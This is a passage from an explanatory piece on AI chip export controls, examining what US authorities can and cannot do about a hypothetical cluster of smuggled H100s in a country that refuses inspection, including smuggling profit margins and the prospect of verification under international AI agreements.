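Suppose 10,000 diverted H100s are in a closed cluster in a country that allows people to own them and refuses to admit foreign inspectors. An informant has given the US authorities the address and every serial number. The authorities have now located all the chips, but this hasn't stopped them from running.

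NVIDIA can revoke the chips' certificates, with the small effects described earlier. Prosecutors can charge the brokers and wait for one to travel to a country that will arrest them. BIS can restrict exports to the companies involved, and sellers can refuse their future orders. These measures punish people and make the next purchase harder.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new remote-access rules and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. A transit country such as Malaysia, which has a large data-centre industry and wants more American chips, has good reason to cooperate. China has less to lose because it is already subject to strict controls on these chips.

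Seizures would deter smugglers only if they were very frequent. At prices reported in October 2026, a smuggler who paid $600,000 for a B300 rack could sell it in China for $2.8 million. Ignoring transport, bribes and the risk of prison, the trade would stay profitable until authorities seized about 79 per cent of the racks. The risk of prison probably deters more brokers than the loss of the goods, but a broker who stays in China may not face that risk.

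If outside enforcement cut off all new supplies, the cluster would fall behind much faster than it shrank. If the computing used in leading training runs kept doubling every six months, a leading run would need 64 times as much after three years, far more than the cluster could supply. The cluster could still run models its owner already had, including for military work.

In Malaysia, the same 10,000 chips would be much more exposed to enforcement. A landlord could end the lease, the power company could disconnect the building, or the police could seize the servers. These actions would require permission or orders from local authorities, but no response from the chips.

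Outsiders could get similar access in China only if the Chinese government agreed to it. Avellar suggests that the methods developed for export controls could later help verify international agreements on AI. Under such an agreement, a government might admit inspectors to particular sites and shut down a cluster that broke the terms. Without an agreement, the United States can find the cluster and punish some of the people who supplied it, but it has no peaceful way to switch the cluster off.
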